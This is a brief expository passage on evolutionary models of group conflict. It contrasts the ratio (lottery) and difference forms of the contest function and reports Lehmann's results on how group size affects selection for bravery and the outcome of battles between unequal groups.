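Suppose two groups of four fight and everybody gives one unit of effort. If one member gives a second unit, that group's chance of winning under the basic lottery rises from 50 to 55.6 per cent. In a battle of 400 against 400, the same extra unit raises it to only 50.06 per cent. Under the ratio form, the benefit of one individual's bravery therefore shrinks as groups grow. Lehmann finds that selection for bravery weakens and eventually vanishes.

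Under the difference form, if a lead of one unit raises the chance of winning to 55 per cent when four people are fighting on each side, it does the same when 400 are. Lehmann shows that selection for bravery then doesn't depend on group size, so people could evolve to risk their lives for a group of any size.

The choice between these forms also affects contests between unequal groups. If everyone contributes one unit of effort, the lottery form gives nine people a 69 per cent chance of beating four, and 900 people the same chance of beating 400. Under the difference form in the last example, the nine would have a 73 per cent chance and the 900 would be almost certain to win. The result then depends on more than the ratio of group sizes, so no single size exponent can describe the contest. Lehmann notes that the difference form suits battles in which a slight superiority in force is decisive.
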